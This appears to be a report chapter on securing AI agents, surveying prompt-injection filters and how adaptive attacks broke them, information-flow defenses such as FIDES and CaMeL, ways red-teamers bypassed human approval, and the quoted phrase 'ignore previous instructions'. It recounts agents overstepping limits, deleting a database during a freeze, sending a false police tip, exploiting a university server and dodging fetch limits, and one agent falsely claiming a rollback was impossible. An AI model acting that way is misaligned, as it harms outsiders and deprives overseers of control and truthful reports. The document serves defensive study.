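The definition of a rogue action in Google's self-assessment does not fit this case, because the attacker is the agent's own user. A $10,000 refund is a rogue action even though this user intends it. The first principle fits better, because the shop's staff, not its customers, control the agent.

Saboo and Dong write that telling the model never to refund more than the order total would not solve the problem, because such instructions are only "soft constraints." They assume that an attacker can trick the model, so they put three defenses outside it. Their work gives developers code for ideas that the 2025 paper only described.

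The first defense is a digital signature. Each agent signs every change it makes to the database with its own key, and the database checks the signature before accepting the change. If an intruder later changes a $149 refund to $10,000, the signature no longer matches. In STRIDE's terms, this protects against tampering and repudiation. It does not stop a confused deputy, because an agent that was tricked by the customer's request would sign the $10,000 refund itself.

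The second is a sandbox, an isolated environment for running the programs the agent writes. It has no network connection, very little memory and a five-second time limit. A program that tried to print the server's secret keys would find only the sandbox's own settings and could not send anything to an outsider.

The third defense is a gateway that works much like a simple policy engine, checking the text that goes into the model and the actions that come out. Unlike the engine in the 2025 paper, the sample gateway can only allow or block an action, so it can't ask a person to approve an unusual refund.

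The sample gateway's rules are also weak. It looks for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", but Saboo and Dong's example attack begins "Ignore all previous instructions", and the extra word gets it past the filter. The gateway would still block the $10,000 refund, because it rejects any change to an order that does not contain the text "149.00". But it would allow a refund of $10,149.00, which contains that text. It would block a legitimate refund of $134.10 on the same order after a 10% restocking fee, although calculating such deductions is part of the agent's job.

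Saboo and Dong recommend testing security rules automatically whenever the software changes, and they supply four tests. The gateway passes all four because the tests use only phrases and amounts that its rules already handle. A better rule would read the refund as a number and compare it with the order's total in the database.

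## What attacks on agents showed about the inherited defenses, 2025 to 2026

The sample gateway that Google published in August 2026 looks for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions." Eight months earlier, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had used that phrase to illustrate a filter that developers should be wary of. He wrote that an attacker can reword an instruction in infinitely many ways, so a list of bad phrases will always miss some.

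### Filtering the input

David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argued against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, a comparison Google had made in its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in 2023. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Unlike a database, it has no separate way of handling instructions, so David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

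He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy." Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, such as Hardy's compiler, but with a language model they can only make attacks less likely and less damaging. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model.

In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), Narisetty, Kore and colleagues at LaunchSafe, which develops security tools for agents, also compare prompt injection with SQL injection but draw a different lesson. They point out that developers beat SQL injection by changing how queries were built, after attempts to recognize malicious queries had failed. They agree with David C that the same fix is not available inside a model, and conclude that a structural defense has to be built outside it.

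The strongest evidence against filtering came in October 2025, when researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions released *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025). They attacked 12 published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to make a model break its own rules). The developers of most of these defenses had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but they had generally tested against fixed collections of known attacks or weak automated ones.

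Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense. In one method, a program proposed an attack, scored the result, kept the most promising versions and revised them over many rounds. They also ran a contest in which more than 500 people tried to break the defenses by hand. The program's results against defenses for prompt injection included these:

| Defense | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
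|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks parts of the prompt so that the model can tell them apart | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector screens text for attacks | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Another detector of this kind | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for repeated actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

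Fixed attacks succeeded only about 1% of the time against Spotlighting and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Díaz and colleagues recommended marking prompts, training on attacks and using guard models. Model Armor is a Google product.

The attackers had some unusual advantages. They could use a lot of computing power, and they could judge how close each attempt had come from the detectors' confidence scores, which a stranger emailing an assistant would not see. The human contestants had only limited information but did even better. On a subset of the tests, they collectively beat every defense, while the program succeeded 69% of the time.

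Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth having against unsophisticated attackers. But combining several detectors did not solve the problem, probably because text that fools one may well fool another.

Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), published in the same month as the agent paper, also reports that Spotlighting and similar defenses became much less effective once attacks adapted to them. Google DeepMind then used an automated attacker to generate effective injections and trained Gemini to ignore them. This lowered the attacks' success rate without much effect on ordinary tasks, though Google DeepMind warned that "no model is completely immune."

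By 2026 some models had become much harder to attack with prompt injection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests by an outside company, Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against coding agents. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Anthropic models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when its automatic checks were on. Without those checks, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's agent, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with a comparable check and 19.03% without one.

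Trajectory Labs had optimized these attacks against an older Anthropic model, so they were not adapted to the models in the test. Attackers who adapted to an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, did better. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic figures that put their success rate at 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred attempts, which a stranger can easily make by emailing an assistant.

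### Tracking where data came from

Two designs from spring 2025, CaMeL from Google DeepMind and the university ETH Zurich and FIDES from Microsoft, are built on the assumption that an attacker will sometimes fool the model. Both use information-flow control, which labels data and keeps the labels attached as software copies and combines it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES and cites Dorothy Denning's 1976 paper on the technique, so the link to older security research is documented.

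Some of the people who wrote the two companies' agent guidance also contributed to these designs. Christoph Kern, who co-wrote Google's agent paper, is one of CaMeL's ten authors. Costa and colleagues thank Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, the last author of Microsoft's taxonomy, for discussions that helped shape their work.

Suppose a user asks the email assistant to summarize the morning's messages and send the summary to Mike, and one message contains a stranger's instruction to forward the latest contract. FIDES would handle the request like this:

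1. The software labels the user's request as trusted. When the mail tool returns the messages, the software labels their text as untrusted and records who may read it.
2. If the main model read this text, everything it did afterward would count as untrusted. The software therefore stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
3. The main model asks a second, "quarantined" model to summarize what is in the variable. The second model reads the stranger's instruction, but it has no tools. The software stores its summary in another variable, also labeled untrusted.
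4. The main model proposes sending the contents of that second variable to Mike.
5. A policy engine checks the labels. The decision to send and Mike's address both came from the user's request, so the engine allows the message even though its content is untrusted.

If the main model had read the messages itself and then tried to forward the contract, the engine would have stopped it, because untrusted text could have influenced the decision. Google's policy engine can also account for what an agent has recently read, which Willison noted fits well with CaMeL. Labels make such a rule more precise, because the software can check whether untrusted text could have affected a particular action.

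FIDES can enforce a second rule, that everyone who receives a piece of information must have permission to read it. If the assistant combines two documents, only people with permission to read both may receive the result. This rule limits the damage even when an attacker influences an action.

Some tasks depend on what a message says, such as adding a meeting to the calendar if anyone has requested one. The main model can query the quarantined model and read only a yes or no answer, which is too short to contain a hidden instruction. The quarantined model extracts the date and time into another variable. An attacker could still put a fake meeting on the calendar.

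### What FIDES costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in four simulated settings, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and never against FIDES. They also never succeeded against an ordinary agent with the label checks added, so the checks alone were enough to stop these attacks. Hiding text in variables lets the agent do more work under those checks, as the completion rates without any attack show:

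| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 84% |
| Label checks only | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% | 42% |
| FIDES | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% | 50% |

A fall from 84% to 50% seems too large to call "modest", as Costa and colleagues do. It happened partly because GPT-4o handled the variables badly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

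FIDES failed other tasks by design. Many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES blocked actions such as scheduling a payment because the file could have come from an attacker. To allow the payment safely, the system would need some other reason to trust the file.

The perfect security result also depends on good labels. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company that deploys an agent doesn't know in advance which types of data attackers will use.

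CaMeL's main model writes the whole plan as a short program before seeing any outside data, and ordinary software runs the program while tracking where each value came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a plan that looks up Bob's email address in a set of messages and then writes to him. An attacker's message could change the address but could not add a step. CaMeL's rules can then block the email because the address came from an untrusted source.

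CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens, according to Narisetty and colleagues. These figures do not show whether CaMeL's design is better than FIDES's, even though its result looks much better, because they come from tests with o3, a later OpenAI model than the one used to test FIDES.

Neither design prevents every attack. A stranger's message can still make a summary false, which matters if the user acts on it. If a user pastes an attacker's text into a request, that text looks trusted. An attacker may also learn something private from an agent's visible behavior, such as an error that occurs only when a certain fact is true. The CaMeL paper demonstrated such a leak in CaMeL itself. When outside text has to determine the action, CaMeL falls back on asking the user.

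### Successors in 2026

CaMeL checks each action just before it happens, so a bad plan may not fail until its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues check the plan before any tool runs. In one of their examples, an agent investigates a security alert and then isolates the affected computer, a step that requires approval from the incident response team. Their software works out the paths the plan could take and looks for one that isolates the computer without approval. If it finds one, it describes it to the model, which can then repair the plan.

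The same check can require that something eventually happens, for example that the agent resolves or escalates every ticket it opens. A policy that only allows or blocks individual actions cannot easily express this. However, the software simplifies loops in the plan, so it may reject some safe plans.

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends the FIDES approach to agents that use a web browser. Four of its seven authors work at Microsoft and also worked on FIDES. Browsers make this difficult because one page can mix a shop's own text with strangers' reviews, and the effect of a click is hard to predict. SPIDES relies on website operators to label the parts of their pages, and on users to list the sites whose operators they trust. It treats every click on a trusted site as potentially serious, because the user may be logged in there. If untrusted text could have influenced the click,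 SPIDES asks the user to approve it.

Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on 28 simulated websites, letting the attacker choose a model's output whenever the model had read untrusted text. Microsoft's red team had advised developers in January 2025 to plan for this situation. SPIDES stopped all 56 attacks with each of five recent models, while a defense based on the browser's usual separation between websites let more than half succeed.

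SPIDES completed between 67% and 86% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model. With two of the models, it completed more than an undefended agent or any other defense tested. For one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, hiding private data kept the model's safety filters from blocking some legitimate tasks. Enforcement outside the model had therefore come to interfere with ordinary tasks much less than GPT-4o's results with FIDES suggested, at least on sites with correct labels. SPIDES treats anything unlabeled on a trusted site as trustworthy and public, so an operator who forgets to label customer reviews leaves the agent exposed to attacks in them.

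Narisetty and colleagues warn that defenses of this type have mostly been tested against fixed attacks, as the filters were before Nasr and colleagues broke them. They ran a small, harder test on Progent, which checks every tool call against a list of permissions. Progent cut the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to get around it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. However, they used a weak model and a single handwritten attack, and they concede that the 2.6% figure may partly reflect a poor attack. SPIDES's test is more convincing on this point because the system already assumes the attacker controls the output, so a cleverer prompt gains nothing. Attacking the labels would still be a useful test.

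### Microsoft's revised taxonomy

SPIDES requested approval an average of 1.84 times per completed task. Zverev and colleagues assumed an ideal user who could always recognize an unsafe request. Microsoft had little reason to expect such users after a year of attacks on real agents. In June 2026, its red team reported that it had exploited the bypassing of human approval more consistently than any other failure.

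The finding came with version 2 of the taxonomy. Microsoft said it revised the taxonomy partly because of its year of attacks on agents and partly because agents that operate a screen had spread. In 2025, the public catalog of vulnerabilities gained 99 entries for software related to the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Free agent software had also spread quickly. One such product, OpenClaw, launched in January 2026. Shortly afterward, an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it, and its plugin marketplace contained 336 malicious plugins.

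Microsoft added seven failures:

| New failure | What happens |
|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A third-party plugin or tool description contains instructions that change the agent's behavior |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent to another goal |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent lies about its identity or permissions, and another agent believes it |
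| Computer use agent visual attack | A screen contains instructions that a person would not notice |
| Session context contamination | Material from early in a session biases later decisions, though no single step looks wrong |
| MCP and plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the tool protocol, for example to override a trusted tool |
| Capability and architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, its instructions or the rules for when it asks for approval |

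The last entry is somewhat at odds with the traditional security assumption that an attacker knows how a system works, which Nasr and colleagues also make. If an agent becomes unsafe once someone learns when it asks for approval, its designers were relying on secrecy. Still, Microsoft's testers often got this information just by asking, and many of their most damaging attacks depended on it.

Microsoft writes that the year's findings confirmed some of its 2025 predictions and "falsified others." Its announcement does not identify the falsified ones, so developers cannot tell which of the original 27 failures deserve less attention. The prediction of memory poisoning held up. The red team saw such poisoning often, usually combined with prompt injection, as in Severi's experiment with the email assistant.

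### Trusting the click

Microsoft's testers got past human approval in several ways. They wore users down with approval requests. In agents where the model controls when approval is requested, they manipulated the model so that no request appeared. They also split a harmful action into small steps, none of which clearly needed approval. In several tests, an outside message led to stolen data or access to further systems with no human involvement after the user started the agent.

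The proposed repairs take most of these decisions away from the model. Fixed rules should determine when the agent asks for approval, and the request should describe the actual tool calls instead of repeating the agent's account. Microsoft also wants agents to break a compound action into its parts before asking, and to require stronger approval for actions that are hard to undo or affect a lot of data. Companies should also watch for unusual numbers of approval requests.

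Fixed rules would help when a permission request never appears, but even a clear request doesn't protect users who don't read it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests are probably safe.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An AI model that reviewed the same commands blocked 89% of them. The testers caught only six commands that the model missed, so using both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

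Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers risked less than real users because they were not working on their own projects. But lower risk does not easily explain why the testers became less careful over time. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners also describe clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

Approval also fails when the request is unclear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

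People seem to review whole plans more carefully than individual actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those plans may be rejected over quality rather than safety, but the rejections show that people read them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) similarly recommends that agents confirm the goal and scope of a task before starting, and make mistakes easy to undo so that users do not have to catch everything in advance.

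Willison asked why anyone should add a defense that offers no guarantee, and the results for the reviewing model partly answer him. A model that misses 11% of dangerous commands is a poor substitute for a fixed rule but much better than a tired person. But *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites tests in which automated reviewers missed some cases of agents exceeding their permissions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

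### Which habits carried over

Sanitizing input and asking users to approve actions failed for a similar reason. Both depend on recognizing danger from how something looks, and attackers can make a harmful instruction look routine.

Limiting authority worked much better, especially when the limit depended on what the agent had read. David C recommends that a model's privileges drop to those of the person whose text it is processing, a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. For example, an assistant that has just read a stranger's email may not open the contract, because the stranger may not open it. FIDES makes the rule less restrictive by letting the quarantined model read the email, so that the main model can keep its privileges.

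Adversarial testing also carried over from software security, but a fixed set of attacks turned out to be a poor test of a defense. Nasr and colleagues argue that even a strong evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken." They advise companies to tell human testers exactly which defenses they face, and researchers to try to break their own designs by hand before publishing.

Methods for securing the software supply chain have transferred only partly to agents. Microsoft tells companies to list every plugin and tool description their agents use, verify signatures and keep versions fixed until someone has checked the changes. These measures stop an attacker from secretly replacing a trusted tool, but a malicious supplier can still sign a description that contained a harmful instruction from the start. Microsoft therefore also recommends scanning descriptions for hidden instructions,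 which has the same problems as other filtering.

Good records are useful whichever defense fails. David C advises logging failed tool calls because attackers will probably need several tries, so the failures may reveal an attack before it succeeds. But according to *From Delegation to Action Approval*, only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did.

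## Agent failures without an attacker, 2025 to 2026

Several well-documented agent failures of 2025 and 2026 involved no attacker. In each, an agent with a legitimate task did something the people running it did not want. Microsoft and Google both included such failures in their 2025 guidance, but most of the methods behind that guidance were designed to keep intruders out.

### A deleted database

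In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. On July 18 he posted that the agent had deleted his live database. According to Fortune (2025), the deletion erased data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze" that was supposed to prevent any changes. Lemkin had also told the agent not to change any code without permission, as The Register reported in *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

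The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Jack Vanlightly writes on his blog that Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back. A few days later, Vanlightly came across a similar case, in which Google's Gemini CLI agent had deleted a user's files.

Most of the Replit story comes from Lemkin's posts, but the company's response supports it. Replit's chief executive apologized, and the company's fixes included separating databases and making rollbacks safer, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*.

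The freeze was evidently only an instruction to the model, the kind Saboo and Dong later called a "soft constraint." If Replit's software had taken away the agent's permission to change the live database, the deletion would have failed however the model interpreted the freeze.

### A false police tip

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. In an automated test, the model was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and performing them, and one page had a tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" nearby, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). But the website contained no description of the perpetrator, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide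 Tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam, and no homicide investigator received it.

Anthropic's instructions prohibited the model from buying things, opening or signing in to accounts, typing in personal information and making destructive submissions, but they did not rule out submitting forms in general. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder advised against relying on a list of prohibitions like this. Under their principle of "fail-safe defaults", a system should refuse everything except what someone has specifically allowed. Allowing the model only to read pages would have prevented the tip even if nobody had thought of police forms, but the test couldn't then have measured how well the model fills in forms.

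Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. The police, who say they heard about it on October 7, called the delay "unacceptable." Anthropic found most of its cases in a review of transcripts that began in July and at first concentrated on cybersecurity tests, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*. Google's third principle is that agents' actions should be observable. This action was observable, since a record of it had existed the whole time, but nobody looked at it for ten weeks.

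The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026). In another, Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a tool on a university's website that it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the server that returned any file it asked for, used this to copy the script's own code, found an injection flaw in it, and ran commands on the server. Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the agency's database without paying the required fee. Claude also used URL shorteners, which replace a web address with a shorter one, to get around limits in its page-fetching tool.

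Anthropic says these cases had minimal impact. Rijo points out that the company did not publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of test runs affected, so outsiders cannot estimate how common such behavior is.

In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. This happened in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic considered these actions much less severe than four earlier incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during separate security tests.

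### Categories and controls

All of these actions would count as rogue actions under Google's 2025 guidance. The table lists the closest entries in Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy, along with a control, consistent with Google's or Microsoft's guidance, that would have limited the harm. The matches are this report's judgment, not Microsoft's.

| Action | Closest 2025 category | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the live database | Excessive agency | No permission to change live data during a freeze |
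| Sending the police tip | User impersonation; hallucinations | Read-only browsing, or approval before submitting a form |
| Querying the state database for free | Excessive agency | Use only of credentials issued for the task |
| Running commands on the university server | Excessive agency; insufficient isolation | A short list of permitted sites and types of request |
| Using URL shorteners | Insufficient isolation | A check on the page actually reached, not just the address |

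None of these controls depends on why the agent acted. An agent without permission to delete a database can't delete it, whether by mistake, on an intruder's orders or for reasons of its own. This is the best answer to the charge that the security tradition only prepares companies for intruders.

Díaz and colleagues recommend asking for human approval only before critical or irreversible actions. This works only if someone recognizes which actions are critical, and a developer could easily treat all web forms alike without thinking of one that goes to homicide detectives. In an automated test, there may also be nobody to ask, so the safe choice is to block the action.

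From the university's perspective, Claude was the attacker in the incident on its server. Under STRIDE, it would count as elevation of privilege, and Kern's methods for preventing injection flaws could have stopped it. So a failure that has no attacker in one company's threat model can be an ordinary attack in another's.

### An agent with no aims of its own

Typical threat models cover attackers misusing software, but not software choosing a goal or looking for ways around a restriction. Microsoft's taxonomy mostly follows this pattern, listing misalignment as an effect of failures that involve an attacker. Google equates accidental rogue actions with misalignment, but attributes them to mistakes in planning, reasoning or sensing the environment.

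The case of the university server doesn't fit that description well. Nobody directed the model to break in, so the action was not malicious in Google's sense. But finding a flaw and writing a working attack for it has little in common with emailing the wrong Mike. Anthropic uses the term "persistence" for Claude's behavior of working around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given.

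A model can be persistent without having aims of its own. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports Anthropic's finding that the models in its earlier security incidents never stopped trying to solve the exercises they had been given. Anthropic described the problem partly as recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when doing so could cause harm.

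Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes case studies in which a model pursues its own aims against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or shaping an evaluation. Anthropic wants developers to measure behaviors such as altering records and hiding a code change. In earlier experiments, it found that models took harmful actions in scenarios involving blackmail and corporate espionage. It has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests.

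Limits on an agent's authority can help in all of these situations, but how strong they need to be depends on the cause of the failure. An agent that misreads an instruction will usually stop at a restriction. An agent that keeps looking for another way may find a gap that no accident would have revealed. Google's protected database types, for example, rely on well-meaning developers. A company with a persistent agent needs limits that would hold against an attacker, which security engineers know how to design.

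Anthropic has already started to treat its models this way. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic classifier that does much the same job as an intrusion detector, but monitors the company's own models. The classifier watches for a model aggressively probing its test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

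Anthropic later reported that when it replayed the October cases, new tooling blocked all of them. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because a persistent model may try a route that was not in the test set. Fixed attacks turned out to be a poor test of prompt injection defenses for the same reason.

Google's risk map has a related gap. It lists only the companies that build products on a model as able to reduce rogue actions, but the model's maker can also train it to stop at a restriction. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic is modifying its training for this purpose. Anthropic also acknowledged that training alone is not yet enough, so both the maker and its customers need to reduce the risk.

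### Harmful users and harm to outsiders

Microsoft's guidance mostly avoids another possible objection to agent guidance, that it assumes the authorized user is benign. Several examples in Microsoft's taxonomy involve harmful users, such as an employee who adds praise to performance records. Security engineers have worried about such users since Anderson's panel in 1972.

Google's guidance is less consistent. Its later definition of a rogue action is based on the user's intent, so the action the customer wanted in the refund example would not count as rogue. The Google DeepMind definition of misalignment quoted by Shostack + Friends Blog depends on the developer's intent. Neither definition covers harm to a third party when the user and the developer both want the harmful action.

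None of the October cases required a hostile user. In the police case, the instructions were incomplete, and the people who wrote them were not the ones affected.

A more serious objection is that a threat model usually covers one company's system and the harm that company might suffer. Google's description of rogue actions includes risks to "organizational reputation, user trust, security, and safety." Safety could cover a university or police department that never agreed to deal with the agent, but a team worried about its own product might not think of it. Outsiders also cannot set the agent's permissions or read its logs. Philadelphia's police learned about the tip only because Anthropic told them.

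Microsoft's guidance addresses harm to outsiders better, since its definition of safety failures includes harm to society. Many ordinary controls also protect outsiders. For example, a gateway that restricts where an agent can connect protects other people's servers as well as the company's reputation.

Failures that share a cause are harder for a single company's threat model to account for. The four security incidents took place in tests built by the same evaluation partner. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, although a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic blamed the three incidents it disclosed in July on a misunderstanding with the partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*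 (2026). If each affected organization had analyzed only its own incident, none would have seen that the incidents shared a cause.

Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million, mainly by looking for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious, or about one for every 2.3 million transcripts reviewed. In the UK test, by contrast, 21% of runs contained unsanctioned actions. The two figures use different thresholds for what counts, and the UK test gave a model a hacking task with internet access and its cyber safeguards turned off. A low rate across all of a company's work therefore doesn't reliably predict what an agent will do under less favorable conditions.

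### Reasoning logs and small steps

Google's observability control calls for logs of an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. These logs can mislead an investigator if the written reasoning does not match what produced the action. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to.

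Even when a model's reasoning accurately reflects the beliefs it is acting on, those beliefs can be false. In one of the security incidents, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence to the contrary. A monitor that accepted this claim would have concluded that nothing real was at stake. Similarly, Lemkin would have lost his data if he had believed the Replit agent's statement about the rollback.

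These cases weaken the argument for recording an agent's reasoning, but not the argument for keeping logs. Díaz and colleagues recommend logging inputs, tool calls and outputs, and ideally the reasoning too. Ordinary software can record the first three without relying on the agent's account. An investigator can use the reasoning as a lead and check it against those records.

The bug bar has a different weakness. It rates one flaw at a time, but an agent can cause serious harm through steps that would each get a low rating or none. On the university server, requesting a file through a script and reading it both looked much like ordinary browsing. The model was already running commands by the time any single step was clearly unacceptable.

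Google and Microsoft have both partly answered this objection. Google's policy engine can take an agent's earlier actions into account, and in 2026 Microsoft added a failure mode for sessions in which no single step looks wrong. Tracking earlier actions works well for a shopping agent, because software can add up what it has spent, but there is no equally simple way to measure how far an agent has strayed from its task. A practical substitute is to end the session or require new approval when the agent first reaches a system not mentioned in the task.

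### The critique from system safety

Safety engineers have their own tradition of dealing with harm that nobody intended. Nancy Leveson, a professor at MIT, argues that accidents in complex systems often happen even when every component works as specified. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Investigators thought the most likely cause was a brief false signal from sensors in the legs as they unfolded, which the software registered as a landing, shutting off the engines too early. Engineers knew the sensors could produce such a signal, and the software met its written requirements.

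This is a challenge to failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the method Microsoft's red team used, because it starts from the ways individual components fail. Leveson's alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from the losses that people want to avoid. Leveson and Thomas set out the steps in their *STPA Handbook* (2018):

1. Define the losses, and the dangerous states of the system that could lead to them.
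2. Draw who or what controls each part of the system, including the feedback each controller receives.
3. For each control action, ask when it would be dangerous to take it, to omit it, to take it at the wrong time or to continue it for the wrong length of time.
4. Work out how each of these could come about.

In the Replit case, the loss is a customer's data, and the dangerous state is a change to live data during a freeze. The agent controls the database, and Lemkin controls the agent. Deleting a table is sometimes reasonable, but not during a freeze. Step 4 reveals two problems. The agent had instructions to observe the freeze, but the freeze apparently wasn't applied to the database, so the database carried out the command. Lemkin also depended on the agent that had caused the damage to tell him whether he could recover the data.

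An engineer could find the same problems with a good data flow diagram, but STRIDE per element would not lead anyone to look for them. The method's checks for the database are tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, which a team would naturally read as things an intruder does. With STPA, the team can analyze the deletion without first identifying an attacker.

Young and Leveson (2014) extended this approach to security in *An Integrated Approach to Safety and Security Based on Systems Theory*. They argue that safety and security engineers both try to prevent losses and differ mainly in whether they expect the cause to be intentional. They want security teams to start with the losses too, instead of a list of threats. Starting with losses would have avoided Microsoft's odd decision to call one agent with too much power a security failure and another a safety failure.

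This work was not about AI agents, and its method would be difficult to use on some of them. An engineer can list the commands for a spacecraft's engines and the conditions in which each is dangerous, but for an agent with a web browser, one command is "click", and the conditions include every page on the internet. STPA is probably most useful for agents with a limited set of tools, such as one that manages a database. Like threat modeling, it depends on how well a team understands its system. Much of the evidence that STPA finds more problems than older methods comes from people who developed it.

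### Agents as insiders

In fall 2026, Microsoft began to describe advanced AI more as an employee who might cause trouble than as software that outsiders might exploit. In October, Satya Nadella argued that companies should treat advanced models like any powerful insider, who might make mistakes or come under someone else's control. He said that authorized people should always be able to stop a model mid-task, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026).

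Anthropic uses a similar idea in a risk report focused on Claude Mythos Preview. The company considers a model that uses its access inside an organization to exploit or tamper with the organization's systems or decisions, for instance by altering safety research results.

This is close to the threat of a rogue administrator, which Kohnfelder and Garg said in 1999 that Microsoft's products could do very little about. Companies can restrict agents more than they could restrict those administrators, who needed almost unlimited power to do their jobs. A company can decide which powers to give an agent and withdraw them when the task ends. It can also use controls developed for trusted staff, such as requiring a second person's approval or sending commands through a safe proxy like Google's.

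The comparison has limits. The prospect of dismissal or prosecution deters some employees, but a company has no obvious equivalent for an agent. A company may also run thousands of copies of the same model, so the same flaw can appear in many places at once, while most employees make different mistakes. The power to stop an agent mid-task helps only if someone notices the problem in time. Lemkin could have stopped the agent at any point, but a command to delete a database can finish before anyone reads it.

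Microsoft addressed its models' own behavior in a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). It would require the models to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

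The rule about failing a task targets the behavior that Anthropic calls persistence. A model that followed it would have given up on the university's tool and either paid the state agency's fee or gone without the data. But the rule would be another soft constraint. Training can make a model follow it more reliably but cannot guarantee that it will, so the company would still need limits outside the model. The rule might not have prevented the police tip, because the instructions did not prohibit submitting forms and the model had no rule to work around.
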